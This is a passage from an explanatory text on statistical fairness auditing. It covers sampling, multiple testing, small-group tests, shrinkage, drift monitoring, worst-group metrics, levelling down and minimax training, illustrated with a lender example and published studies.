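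Groups with rates near 0 or 1 need smaller samples, because their estimated rates vary less. The largest standard error is minimised when each group's sample size is proportional to r(g) × [1 − r(g)]. For 10,000 of the lender's applicants, that means about 1,400 from E and between 2,090 and 2,180 from each of the others. Every group's rate would then have a standard error of 0.011, compared with 0.040 for E and 0.007 for A in the original sample. The lender would have to reweight the groups to recover the population average, whose standard error would rise only from 0.005 to 0.0065. The main difficulty is recruitment, because without a list of E's members, the lender would have to screen about 140,000 applicants to find 1,400 of them.

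The best allocation depends on rates that the auditor does not yet know. *An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation* (Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub, 2025) addresses this with an algorithm that collects data one person at a time. After each observation, the algorithm updates its estimate of the variance in that person's group. It then chooses the next group using an upper confidence bound, a deliberately high estimate that allows for uncertainty, so it keeps sampling groups whose variance is still poorly known.

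An auditor of a language model may have plenty of test cases but a limited number of queries. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) starts with a stratified sample, balanced by group and, where possible, by true label. It then chooses further queries based on the answers so far.

Ajarra and Basu go further by using queries that each contain one person from every group. The model's owner returns only the differences between the decisions. If the auditor knows what type of model it is, the number of queries grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², at a rate that depends on how complex that type is. But a query about k groups still needs k people, and the method covers only selection rates, which don't require true labels.

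A shortage of labels often limits how precisely an auditor can estimate error rates. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) uses unlabelled cases to make estimates for small groups more precise. An earlier method did this by assuming a particular mathematical relationship between scores and outcomes, and could give very precise but wrong estimates when that assumption failed. The newer method does not need the assumption. It can reduce the number of labels an auditor needs, but each group must still have some labelled members.

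## How can a report separate real gaps from sampling noise?

Suppose a model selects 2 of the 10 people in a group. The observed selection rate is 0.20, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.56. The model would select 2 or more people only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were at the lower end, and 2 or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were at the upper end. With a true rate of 0.50, it would select 2 or fewer about 5.5% of the time, so if the average rate is 0.50, the data cannot rule out that the group does as well as the average.

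Group E would be in this position if the lender had run a pilot with 1,000 applicants and the same selection rates. In the full sample, the lender selected 20 of E's 100 applicants, and the exact interval runs from 0.13 to 0.29, well below 0.50. A reader can tell these two cases apart if the report gives an interval next to each rate. Separating real gaps from sampling noise becomes harder when the report covers many groups.

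### False alarms when an auditor tests every group

If a model treats 100 groups identically and an auditor tests each one at the 5% level, about five will look significantly different by chance. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99%. The auditor should expect about 130 false alarms with the 2,592 groups of the European audit.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but with 2,592 groups it requires a p-value below 0.00002. If half the population is rejected, even rejecting all ten members of a group gives a p-value of 0.002, so no result for a group of ten could pass.

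The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. The auditor sorts the p-values of the K groups from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/K, and flags the first k groups.

The next table tests the lender's groups, comparing each one with everyone outside it.

| Group | Gap from everyone else | 95% interval | p-value |
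|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.040 | 0.020 to 0.060 | 0.00006 |
| B | +0.029 | 0.007 to 0.050 | 0.009 |
| C | −0.118 | −0.145 to −0.091 | below 0.00001 |
| D | +0.052 | 0.002 to 0.102 | 0.040 |
| E | −0.303 | −0.382 to −0.224 | below 0.00001 |

Without a correction, all five gaps are significant. Bonferroni, with a cut-off of 0.01, removes only D, and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps all five. A and B have the same selection rate, and their gaps are small advantages that exist largely because C and E lower the rate they are compared with. In a large sample, a test of whether a gap is exactly zero will find almost every gap significant, so the auditor also needs to decide how large a gap matters.

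### A separate test for small groups

Many audits use a fixed threshold, such as flagging any gap above 0.10. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, replace it with a test that takes group size into account. For large groups they prove that the estimated gap is approximately normal, with standard error

√[r(g)(1 − r(g))/n(g) + r(rest)(1 − r(rest))/n(rest)].

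This formula gives the intervals in the table above, but it can fail badly for small groups. In one split of the Adult data, the test set had two girls under 18 in the racial category "Other", and the model predicted a high income for neither. With an observed rate of 0, the first term under the root is zero, and the interval for the gap ran from −0.204 to −0.192. This interval excludes zero, so it would indicate a real disparity based on only two people in the group. The bootstrap gave the same interval, because every resample of two identical outcomes is the same.

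Ferrara and colleagues therefore switch to a Bayesian estimate whenever the number of people selected or the number rejected is below 30, either inside the group or outside it.

1. They start from a flat Dirichlet prior, which treats every way of dividing the population among the four categories as equally likely.
2. They treat the observed counts as a multinomial sample. The updated distribution is again a Dirichlet, with parameters equal to each count plus one.
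3. A program draws many sets of four shares from this distribution and calculates the gap for each set.
4. The middle 95% of these gaps forms the interval. If it excludes zero, the test reports a violation.

For the two girls, this interval runs from −0.190 to 0.488. In the lender's pilot, the two methods give different results for group E. The large-sample interval, −0.55 to −0.05, would count as a violation, but the Bayesian interval, about −0.44 to +0.02, would not.

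The same calculation shows which groups are too small to test. When a model rejects half of the population, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections for a significant result, so E's eight in the pilot are one too few. When a model rejects 90% of the population, even a group with no approvals needs at least 35 members to reach significance. Ferrara and colleagues call the region below such limits the "no-power" zone.

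The choice of prior matters a lot in tiny groups, as the smoothing constant does for differential fairness. Under the flat prior, the two girls' estimated selection rate is 0.25, above the 0.20 for everyone else, so a group with no positive predictions appears to have a slight advantage. When the team based the prior on the training data instead, most of the interval moved below zero. In a group of 210 members, the choice of prior hardly mattered.

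The team also checked how stable the conclusions are by retraining and auditing models on 20 random splits of each dataset. For one small group in the COMPAS data, a fixed threshold of 0.10 indicated a violation in about half of the splits, while the new test never did. For a larger group, the threshold again gave inconsistent results, while the test indicated a violation in every split. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* cites two other studies of this instability. Barrainkua and colleagues (2024) showed that resampling can change conclusions about fairness, and Rosenblatt and Witter (2024) examined how uncertainty can reverse the ranking of models by fairness.

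For the small group, consistency is only weak evidence in favour of the test, since a test with very wide intervals will consistently detect no gap. The procedure also tests one group at a time, so an auditor with hundreds of groups still has to correct for multiple testing.

### Bounds that hold for all groups at once

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès distinguish between certifying that a model performs adequately for certain groups and flagging groups for which it performs badly. They consider a false certificate more harmful than a false flag, so they apply a stricter standard to certificates: with 95% probability, all of them must be correct.

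To achieve this, they calculate a margin of error that covers all the groups simultaneously:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample from the audit data.
2. For each group, calculate how far the resampled gap is from the observed gap, and multiply this error by a weight that depends on the group's size.
3. Record the largest weighted error across all groups.
4. Repeat many times, take the 95th percentile of these largest errors, and convert it back into a margin for each group.

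The procedure resamples people rather than groups, so it accounts for overlap between groups. If two groups share most of their members, their errors rise and fall together, so the margins can be narrower than those from a Bonferroni correction.

Without the weights, nearly all of the largest errors would come from tiny groups, and every group would get a margin as wide as theirs. The first version uses the square of each group's share as its weight, which makes the bootstrap reliable but leaves small groups with useless bounds. In the lender example, E's margin would be 2,500 times as wide as A's. A second version rescales the errors so that margins grow only in proportion to 1/√(group size), down to a minimum share that the auditor chooses. With a minimum of 1%, E's margin would be about seven times as wide as A's. For groups below the minimum, margins again widen very quickly.

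The guarantee is exact only in large samples. In simulations with a target of 90%, all the bounds held in 81–87% of trials with 100 or 200 cases, and in 88–91% with 1,600.

To flag groups, Cherian and Candès use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, but test whether each gap exceeds a tolerance rather than whether it is zero. With a tolerance of 0.05 below the average, the lender's audit would flag C and E but not A, B and D, which have small advantages. They prove that the procedure limits the false discovery rate in large samples when the groups do not overlap, or when the outcome is yes-or-no. In tests on Californian income data with a limit of 10%, the actual rate was below 5%.

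An audit of COMPAS applied both methods to records of 6,781 defendants. It flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average. Among African-American defendants, it flagged the younger groups, and it flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, whatever their race or sex. An audit by race alone would have missed this age pattern. With a limit of 10% on the false discovery rate, roughly one flag in ten could be wrong, and the auditor can't tell which.

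The certificates concerned a different rate, the share of defendants labelled high-risk who went on to reoffend. Cherian and Candès found with 90% confidence that this share was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for African-American defendants than for white defendants. The developer of COMPAS had defended the tool by citing equality on this measure. But the flagging method also identified women, women under 25 and white women under 25 as groups with a substantially lower share than average.

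These guarantees apply to one trained model. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) instead estimates disparities in the population the training data come from, so a developer can examine them before choosing a model.

### Borrowing information from related groups

The methods so far estimate each group's rate from its own members. We can instead assume that related groups have similar rates and use data from all of them. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, but a regression with one effect per attribute has only 11 coefficients, including the baseline, or 56 with an interaction for every pair of attributes. Each coefficient is estimated from far more people than a single group contains.

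Herlihy and colleagues take this approach in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. In *Model-based Metrics* (2021), Miller and colleagues fit a statistical model of a predictor's scores and calculate each group's performance from it. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) uses Bayesian models for the same purpose.

Many such methods produce a compromise between the group's own rate and a prediction from the other groups:

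estimate = w × observed rate + (1 − w) × predicted rate, where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Here σ is the standard error of the group's observed rate and τ² is the variance of true rates around their predictions. This method, called shrinkage, makes the estimate statistically biased towards the prediction, but for a small group the reduction in noise usually outweighs the bias.

In the lender's pilot, the noise-corrected variance between groups and the squared standard error for group E are both 0.016, so w = 0.5. E's estimate is about 0.32, halfway between its own rate of 0.20 and the unweighted mean of 0.438. In the full sample, w is 0.93 and the estimate is 0.22.

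This method can understate E's shortfall if E really is exceptional. Most of the variance of 0.016 comes from E itself. If the lender estimated τ² from the other four groups, which have fairly similar rates, it would be about 0.002. Then w would be 0.12, and E's estimated selection rate would be 0.46. E's shortfall would shrink from 30 percentage points to 4, because the method assumes that E resembles groups that were treated much better.

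Regression carries the same risk for combinations of attributes. In the gerrymandering example, a regression with separate effects for race and sex predicts a selection rate of one half for every combination, although the true rates are 0 and 1. An interaction term solves the problem if there are enough data to estimate it. When data are scarce, a method that penalises interactions will pull the estimates for small groups towards one half, and those may be the groups the audit was meant to find. A report that uses shrinkage should therefore print the raw rates and group sizes alongside the adjusted rates.

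### The significant excess

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a score called "significant excess", which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of a group's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. A report can average this score over all groups. The paper uses the intervals of Ferrara and colleagues, which compare each group with everyone else.

| Group | Absolute gap, full sample | Significant excess, full sample | Significant excess, pilot |
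|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.118 | 0.091 | 0.032 |
| E | 0.303 | 0.21 | 0 |

For C, the excess in the full sample is 0.118 − 1.96 × 0.0138 = 0.091. E has only 20 selected applicants, so its interval comes from the Bayesian method (the large-sample formula would give 0.22). E has a higher score than C in the full sample but a lower one in the pilot, although the selection rates are the same in both samples.

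The score removes most of the noise found in an ordinary average of absolute gaps, but some remains because the intervals are not corrected for multiple testing. In the earlier example of 100 equally accurate groups, chance alone produced an average gap of about 0.045, while the average significant excess is about 0.001. But a group with too few members contributes nothing to the score, however large its gap.

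The paper also presents a training method, SAFER, which penalises a neural network only for gaps that the training data support:

1. It replaces each yes-or-no decision with a steep but smooth function of the model's score, so that the training program can calculate how small changes to the model affect each gap.
2. For each group, it calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the data fit two rates (one for the group and one for everyone else) with how well they fit a single shared rate. The square root of the resulting statistic is roughly the gap measured in standard errors.
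3. It penalises the part of the gap beyond 1.96 of these standard errors. Within each training step the program holds this threshold fixed, so that the model cannot reduce the penalty by making its estimates more uncertain.
4. It adds a very small penalty on every gap, because otherwise training nearly stops when a gap approaches the threshold.

In the pilot, E's gap is 1.97 standard errors by the likelihood ratio and 2.38 by the large-sample formula. The likelihood-ratio figure is barely over the threshold, so SAFER would hardly penalise the gap.

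The main experiments use the gap in true positive rates. The table compares SAFER with an ordinary penalty on squared gaps, showing each method's lowest log loss among the settings that cut the average significant excess by at least half. Log loss measures prediction error and penalises confident mistakes heavily.

| Dataset | Groups | Positive training cases per group | Log loss, SAFER | Log loss, ordinary penalty |
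|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 228 | 5 | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| COMPAS | 35 | 36 | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| German Credit | 32 | 11 | 0.535 | 0.536 |
| Taiwan Credit | 285 | 12 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| US health coverage | 71 | 104 | 0.520 | 0.522 |

SAFER did best on every dataset, with the clearest advantage on Adult, where groups were smallest. The comparison somewhat favours SAFER, because it trains on the same fairness score used to compare the methods.

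On German Credit, where an ordinary model had almost no significant gaps, SAFER with the threshold left log loss at about 0.53 even under a strong penalty. Without the threshold, log loss rose to 0.69, which is what a model would get by predicting 50% for everyone. On COMPAS, removing the threshold made no difference, so SAFER's advantage there must come from its other components, such as the smoothed decisions.

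Researchers used a simulation to test whether the ordinary penalty fits noise, giving some groups a true positive rate 15 percentage points below that of the main group. For groups with about six positive training cases, the ordinary penalty reduced the average gap by 0.090 on the training data but only 0.037 on new data. SAFER reduced it by 0.098 on the training data and 0.071 on new data, with a similar log loss. SAFER also left smaller gaps than the ordinary penalty in the larger disadvantaged groups, but those differences were not statistically significant.

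SAFER's main limitation is that it applies almost no correction to a gap that is real but not statistically significant. In the same simulation, the planted gap of 15 points was significant in about 9% of runs for groups with five positive cases, 52% with 30, and 95% with 120. The researchers suggest a less strict significance level as one way to protect smaller groups, although this loses some accuracy.

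### Repeated checks after deployment

A lender that tests its model every week has another multiple-testing problem. Even with only one group, weekly tests at the 5% level on independent data have a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm within a year. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this effect in monitoring language models that grade other models' answers. A standard test on a rolling window of recent data raised false alarms in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed on one dataset, and in 67% on another.

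Some monitors accumulate evidence instead of testing each week separately. Roy and colleagues track the gap in error rates between patients with commercial insurance and patients who have Medicaid or no insurance, in windows of 1,200 patients. For each window, their monitor takes the gap's increase over its baseline, subtracts an allowance of 0.005, and adds the result to a running total that never falls below zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold of at least 0.15. If the gap widened by 0.055, the alarm would take at least three windows. The developer must tune the threshold to balance false alarms against delay.

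*E-FairDrift*, a 2026 method for deployed models, uses a test that stays valid however often someone looks at the results. The test can be understood as a series of bets. Suppose the acceptable error rate for a group is 10%. The stake starts at 1 and is multiplied by 2.8 after each error and by 0.8 after each correct decision. At an error rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the error rate rises to 30%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 20 cases.

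With many groups, the monitor sorts the stakes from largest to smallest and flags the top k if the k-th is at least K/(0.05 × k), where K is the number of groups. This limits the false discovery rate even when groups overlap. With 100 groups, flagging a single group requires a stake of at least 2,000. In the example, reaching that stake takes about 50 cases instead of 20, so monitoring many groups requires fewer extra cases than one might expect.

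E-FairDrift also searches for the groups itself, using signals such as the model's confidence and errors, so it can work without demographic labels. In simulations, it detected harmful changes in hidden groups in 53% of streams when the change was moderate and 77% when it was severe. It did far better than monitoring the overall rate and nearly as well as a monitor that was given the groups. None of the methods raised an alarm in 30 streams without a change. The researchers rightly describe this as a sanity check, because a false alarm rate of nearly 10% could also produce this result.

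### When the smallest groups have no findings

Himmelreich and colleagues argue that small groups are a moral problem as well as a statistical one. Disadvantaged groups are often under-represented in data, so a rule that relaxes the standard for small groups may relax it for the people most in need of protection. They propose three requirements for a fairness measure:

- Minimal justice: the standard must not be lower for some groups than for others.
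- Consistent conceptualisation: the formula must apply the same idea of fairness throughout, without exempting a few badly treated people.
- Incentive compatibility: the measure must not reward people for collecting less data or making predictions they know to be wrong.

They object to the size-weighted deviation on the first ground, much as Foulds and colleagues do, and also on the third. The lender could recruit more applicants from E until they made up 10% of the sample. If every group's selection rate stayed the same, E's score would rise from 0.003 to 0.027, and the lender would look less fair only because it had collected more data.

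Their own proposal asks whether every group gets good enough performance, rather than equal performance. An "optimist" presumes that the model is good enough for everyone until the data show otherwise. A "pessimist" presumes the opposite. For each group, they calculate

rate ± 1.64 × standard error.

The optimist reports the lowest upper limit of any group, and the pessimist the lowest lower limit. They use accuracy, but selection rates show how the two differ. Group E determines all four figures.

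| Sample | Optimist's figure | Pessimist's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 10 members of E | 0.41 | 0 |
| Full sample, 100 members of E | 0.27 | 0.13 |

If the lender required a selection rate of at least 0.40 for every group, the optimist would accept the model after the pilot and reject it after the full study. A lender who wanted the model accepted would therefore have a reason to stop collecting data after the pilot. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which applies to any audit that a model passes when no significant gap is found.

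They looked for the problem on 18 datasets by retraining models with increasing amounts of data from the groups that determined each figure. Both figures tended to rise, apparently because the models improved. This is only somewhat reassuring, because they measured accuracy partly on the training data, and an outside auditor who collects more test cases does not improve the model.

The pessimist's rule removes the incentive to avoid collecting data, but small groups then dominate the result. On the German Credit data, a group of two men brought the pessimist's figure for accuracy down to 0.12. Under the formula, a group with an observed accuracy of 0.80 needs 44 members to be certified at 0.70. An audit of thousands of combinations under this rule would almost never approve a model, good or bad. The rule may still suit uses where a mistake would be very harmful, and the authors suggest choosing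 between the two rules according to the ethical risks.

The main argument for still requiring significance, from Ferrara and colleagues, is that an audit without it reports spurious violations in small groups. They also note that the test corrects the opposite error, where a fixed threshold misses a modest but well-established gap in a large group. This is a good reason not to treat E's pilot result as proof of unfairness, but it is not a reason to approve the model.

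*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends calling such groups "unresolved". The report would give their raw gaps, intervals and sizes, and the smallest gap the audit could have detected. The auditor could then collect more data, combine the group with similar ones, or apply a rule that does not depend on significance. Using this label seems the best answer to the moral objection, because it holds every group to the same standard without treating missing evidence as a pass. In the pilot, the lender would report that group E could be anywhere from 44 percentage points below everyone else to 2 points above.

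Some groups will always be too small for this to work. For them, the paper recommends evidence about the decision process: which features the model uses, how a protected attribute could influence the outcome, and what the organisation has done in the past. If the lender's model penalises a type of employment that is common only in group E, an auditor can find that out without data on more applicants.

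## What does a worst-group deviation leave out, and what does it reward?

The maximum deviation would describe only one group even if every group were large enough for its rate to be known exactly. The table compares the lender's current model with three invented alternatives. All four models approve 5,000 of the 10,000 applicants, so the population average is 0.50 for each.

| | Applicants | Current model | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
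|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, A | 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Selection rate, B | 3,000 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Selection rate, C | 1,500 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Selection rate, D | 400 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Selection rate, E | 100 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Maximum deviation from 0.50 | | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Average deviation from 0.50, weighted by size | | 0.036 | 0.180 | 0.006 | 0.135 |
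| Mean absolute deviation (every group counts equally) | | 0.110 | 0.116 | 0.098 | 0.139 |
| Variance (every group counts equally) | | 0.021 | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.025 |

The current model and Models 2 and 3 have the same maximum deviation. Under the current model, the extreme group has 100 members, and 30 more approvals would bring it to the average. Under Model 2, it has 3,000 members and would need 900 more approvals. Under Model 3, group E sets the maximum because its approval rate is above average, and no group is more than 2 percentage points below average. A report can remove some of this ambiguity by giving the extreme group's name, its size and the direction of its gap.

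The maximum also does not reflect improvements outside the worst group. If the lender moved 150 approvals from A to C, C would reach the average and A would be only one point below it. The size-weighted average deviation would fall from 0.036 to 0.016, but the maximum would stay at 0.30. If E received 20 extra approvals instead, the maximum would fall to 0.10. C would then be as far below average as E, so further approvals for E alone would not reduce the maximum.

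The maximum and the averages can rank models in opposite orders, as they do for Model 4 and the current model. Model 4's maximum deviation is half that of the current model, but every group is at least 12 points from the average. Under Model 4, B and C together receive 675 fewer approvals than they would at the average rate, compared with a shortfall of 180 for C and E under the current model. All three average-type summaries in the table favour the current model.

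### What the averages count

The mean absolute deviation and the variance ignore group size. Model 2's mean absolute deviation is therefore only slightly higher than the current model's, although Model 2's worst-treated group is 30 times as large. The size-weighted average differs clearly between the two models, but it would barely change if the lender rejected everyone in E.

Economists have long studied how to summarise unequal incomes, and Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, apply their generalised entropy indices to models. They give each person a benefit b, which for selection rates is 1 if the model approves the person and 0 if not. With μ as the mean benefit and n as the number of people, the version they use in their experiments is

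(1/2n) Σ [(b/μ)² − 1].

This index is zero when everyone has the same benefit, and it falls whenever some benefit moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one without reversing their order. It also splits exactly into two parts. The between-group part is the index that would result if everyone received their group's mean benefit, and the within-group part is a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group. The between-group part works out as

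size-weighted variance of the group rates / (2μ²).

For the lender, the between-group share of the whole index is 0.0028/0.5 ≈ 0.006. About 99% of the inequality is therefore within groups, as expected, since the lender approves half of the applicants and rejects the other half.

Speicher and colleagues measure unfairness to individuals using a different benefit, which is 2 for an undeserved positive decision, 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an undeserved rejection. When they varied the decision threshold of a logistic regression on the COMPAS data, the whole index reached about 0.6, while the part between groups defined by race and gender never exceeded about 0.01. They then used an existing method to equalise false negative rates between white and non-white defendants. As they tightened the constraint, inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily, and the whole index also rose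 over part of the range.

This is a useful warning about side effects, but group disparities still matter even though the between-group share is small. Lum and colleagues point out that demographic disparities matter in their own right, and that measures of inequality between individuals address a different problem. The between-group share also depends on how finely the evaluator divides people. Splitting groups never reduces it, and it would be 100% if every person were a separate group.

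The between-group index also depends on which outcome the evaluator counts. In an example from the paper, one group contains 70% of the truly negative people and another contains 30%. One classifier has a false positive rate of 0.8 for the larger group and 0.6 for the smaller, and a second classifier has the reverse. The index is 0.06 for the first and 0.04 for the second, which the paper presents as an advantage of taking group size into account. But the size-weighted variance is 0.0084 for both. The index differs because the benefit is a correct negative decision, and the mean benefit is 0.26 for the first classifier and 0.34 for the second. If the evaluator counted false positives instead, the second classifier would have the higher index, at 0.010 compared with 0.008.

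Another version, which Lum and colleagues include in their list of summary measures, counts every group equally. For the lender it gives 0.044, nearly eight times the size-weighted figure, so a report that uses an entropy index has to specify which version it uses.

### Three figures instead of one

*An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* reports the average, maximum and variance of the absolute differences in a counterfactual error rate between all pairs of groups. This error rate compares the prediction with what would have happened to a patient without treatment. This matters because doctors treat the patients whom a model flags, and if the treatment works, a correct warning can look like a false alarm.

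The variance of the differences between pairs of groups helps show whether one group stands apart. Suppose five groups have rates spaced evenly from 0.20 to 0.55. The pairwise differences have an average of 0.175, a maximum of 0.35 and a variance of 0.009. If four groups instead have a rate of 0.55 and one has 0.20, the maximum is still 0.35, but the average falls to 0.14 and the variance rises to 0.033.

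However, the three figures would be the same if four groups had a rate of 0.20 and one had 0.55. All three come from absolute differences, so they don't show whether the outlying group is disadvantaged or advantaged relative to the rest. They also don't account for group sizes. The evaluator still needs the table of rates to interpret them.

### The case for the maximum

The best argument for the maximum is that it limits the deviation of every group. If the maximum deviation is 0.05, no group in the audit is more than 5 percentage points from the average. An average deviation of 0.05 gives no group that guarantee. If the lender rejected all 100 members of E and changed nothing else, the size-weighted average deviation would rise only from 0.036 to 0.039, while the maximum would rise from 0.30 to 0.50. An average that counts groups equally would reflect E's treatment better when there are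 five groups, but with a hundred groups, one badly treated group would again have little effect on it. Conditional value-at-risk, which averages the gaps over a chosen worst fraction, is a compromise between the maximum and the average, but it can also miss a single small group.

The maximum deviation is good for detecting a disparity but is a poorer target for training, because a developer can reduce it without helping the group that had the largest deviation.

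### Cutting the gap by levelling down

A group's level is the rate its members get, and its deviation is how far that rate is from everyone else's. The next table shows two ways to reduce the lender's maximum deviation from 0.30 to 0.05.

| | Current model | Reject more people | Approve more people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, A and B | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Selection rate, C | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
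| Selection rate, D | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Selection rate, E | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Total approved | 5,000 | 2,495 | 5,120 |
| Maximum deviation | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Lowest selection rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.46 |

In the middle column, 2,505 people lose their loans and nobody in E gains one. In the last column, the lender approves 120 more people from C and E. The maximum deviation is the same in both, but the lowest selection rate distinguishes them.

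Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that levelling down is a normal result of how developers enforce fairness. Most methods look for the most accurate classifier whose group rates are nearly equal. Changing a decision reduces accuracy least when the classifier was unsure about it, and every group has such cases. Closing a gap therefore loses the least accuracy when the method raises the worse-served group's rate part of the way and lowers the better-served group's rate to meet it.

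Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developer first relabels some uncertain Black patients as high risk. This finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms, and the developer stops when the loss of accuracy becomes unacceptable. If a gap remains, the developer can close it by relabelling some white patients as low risk. The system then misses more cancers among white patients without finding any more among Black patients.

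Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example from the Fairlearn library on the Adult income data, with deeper decision trees than the original. They equalised selection rates, true positive rates and true negative rates in turn. Each time, the gap closed partly because the better-served group's rate fell. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision narrowed gaps in recall by lowering the average recall of every group.

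The team acknowledges that the Adult result doesn't by itself establish that the losses were avoidable. They therefore tried a minimum rate constraint, which requires every group's rate to reach some floor. With this constraint, women's selection rate could rise to equal men's while men's stayed the same. This reduced accuracy more than ordinary equalisation did, so lowering men's rate had been necessary to preserve accuracy, but not to help women. These results come from the training data.

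A floor on selection rates also has a weakness, because a lender can meet it by approving everyone. In the Adult experiment, once men and women had equal rates, raising the floor further increased both rates together and reduced accuracy. Extra approvals can also harm borrowers, since those who default may be worse off than if they had been refused. The argument against levelling down is strongest for benefits like correct diagnoses, which help the patient and which one group can receive without taking them from another.

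### Can levelling down be justified?

Philosophers have debated levelling down for decades. A strict egalitarian, who values equality for its own sake, can accept an outcome that is worse for some people and better for nobody. Most egalitarians also care about welfare and would not accept it. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider several defences of levelling down.

Kuppler and colleagues see no obvious reason why some people should deserve or need a higher chance of a wrong prediction than others. This is a reasonable objection to unequal error rates, but it does not explain why adding errors for one group would be an improvement when the other group's errors stay the same.

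Another reply concerns scarce resources and entrenched advantages. A college that has spent heavily on men's sports may be unable to fund women's sports at the same level, so fairness requires cutting the men's budget. By the paper's definition this is not pure levelling down, because the cut makes someone else's gain possible. The same is true of a lender with only 5,000 loans to give, and of any ranking, where one candidate can rise only if another falls. In these cases, the remedy has to lower the favoured group's rate.

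Levelling down can also be a form of protest. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. A developer could withhold a model's full accuracy from everyone until it worked well enough for a neglected group. But the same tactic can serve the opposite purpose. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them, which reduced the measured gap in access to zero without benefiting Black residents. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971.

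Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that levelling down can sometimes be justified, but that fairness software applies it without anyone making the case for it. To address this practical complaint, developers need only report each group's rate before and after an adjustment, as well as the change in the gap.

### Training for the worst group's level

Minimax training aims directly at the level. It looks for the model h that makes the highest group error as low as possible:

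minimise over h: max over groups k of error(k, h).

Adding errors to a well-served group can never improve this figure. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, solve the problem with a game like the one for limiting deviations:

1. The program gives each group a weight equal to its share of the population.
2. The learner trains the model with the lowest weighted error.
3. The program multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × the group's error), where η is a learning rate, so groups with more errors gain influence.
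4. After the last round, the program outputs a randomised mixture of all the trained models.

If the learner always finds the best model, the highest group error is within ε of the optimum after ln K/(2ε²) rounds, where K is the number of groups. For ε = 0.01, that is about 8,000 rounds with five groups and 39,000 with 2,592. The groups may overlap, and the finished model doesn't need anyone's group as an input.

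The weights in this game are never negative. Methods that equalise error rates sometimes need negative weights, which reward the learner for getting a well-served group's cases wrong.

A minimax model is also at least as good for every group as any equal-error model of the same type. If the equal-error model has an error of 0.38 for every group, the minimax model's highest group error can't exceed 0.38, so none of its group errors can.

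On the COMPAS data, with groups defined by race and by sex, the minimax model's group errors ranged from about 0.295 to 0.325. Equalising the errors with the reductions method put every group between 0.38 and 0.39, so every group, including the worst-served, had a higher error than under the minimax model. Diana and colleagues used the same kind of classifier for both methods and measured errors on the training data. On a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals grouped by season, the equal-error model differed from the minimax model only in its larger errors for autumn and winter.

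In minimax training, several models may share the same highest group error but differ greatly in their errors for other groups. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) therefore also requires that no group could do better without another doing worse. Diana and colleagues offer a version that minimises overall error while keeping every group's error below a chosen limit. This version is essential for false positive rates, because a model that never predicts a positive has a false positive rate of zero for every group. On COMPAS, the model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 0.37 for its worst group. Limiting that rate to 0.05 gave an overall error of 0.39, and reducing it to zero gave 0.44.

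*OxonFair* (2024), a paper on a fairness toolkit, notes that some models are already minimax optimal after ordinary training, so minimax training gives indistinguishable results. For example, a large neural network that fits its training data perfectly has zero training error for every group, even if it does badly on new cases from some of them.

### Tests on several attributes at once

Martinez and colleagues compared minimax training with other methods on a model that uses intensive care notes to predict whether a patient will die. They combined age (adult or senior), ethnicity (white or non-white) and the actual outcome into eight groups, which each made up between 0.4% and 57% of the data. They reported the average accuracy, the worst group's accuracy and the largest difference between groups. "Equalised afterwards" in the table means they adjusted the model's decisions to bring the group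 accuracies together.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst group's accuracy | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.5% | 19.0% | 80.5 points |
| Sampling all groups equally | 79.4% | 66.8% | 22.6 points |
| Fairness constraint by Zafar and colleagues | 86.2% | 32.0% | 62.9 points |
| The same, equalised afterwards | 62.8% | 51.5% | 17.8 points |
| Minimax training | 76.2% | 72.6% | 17.1 points |
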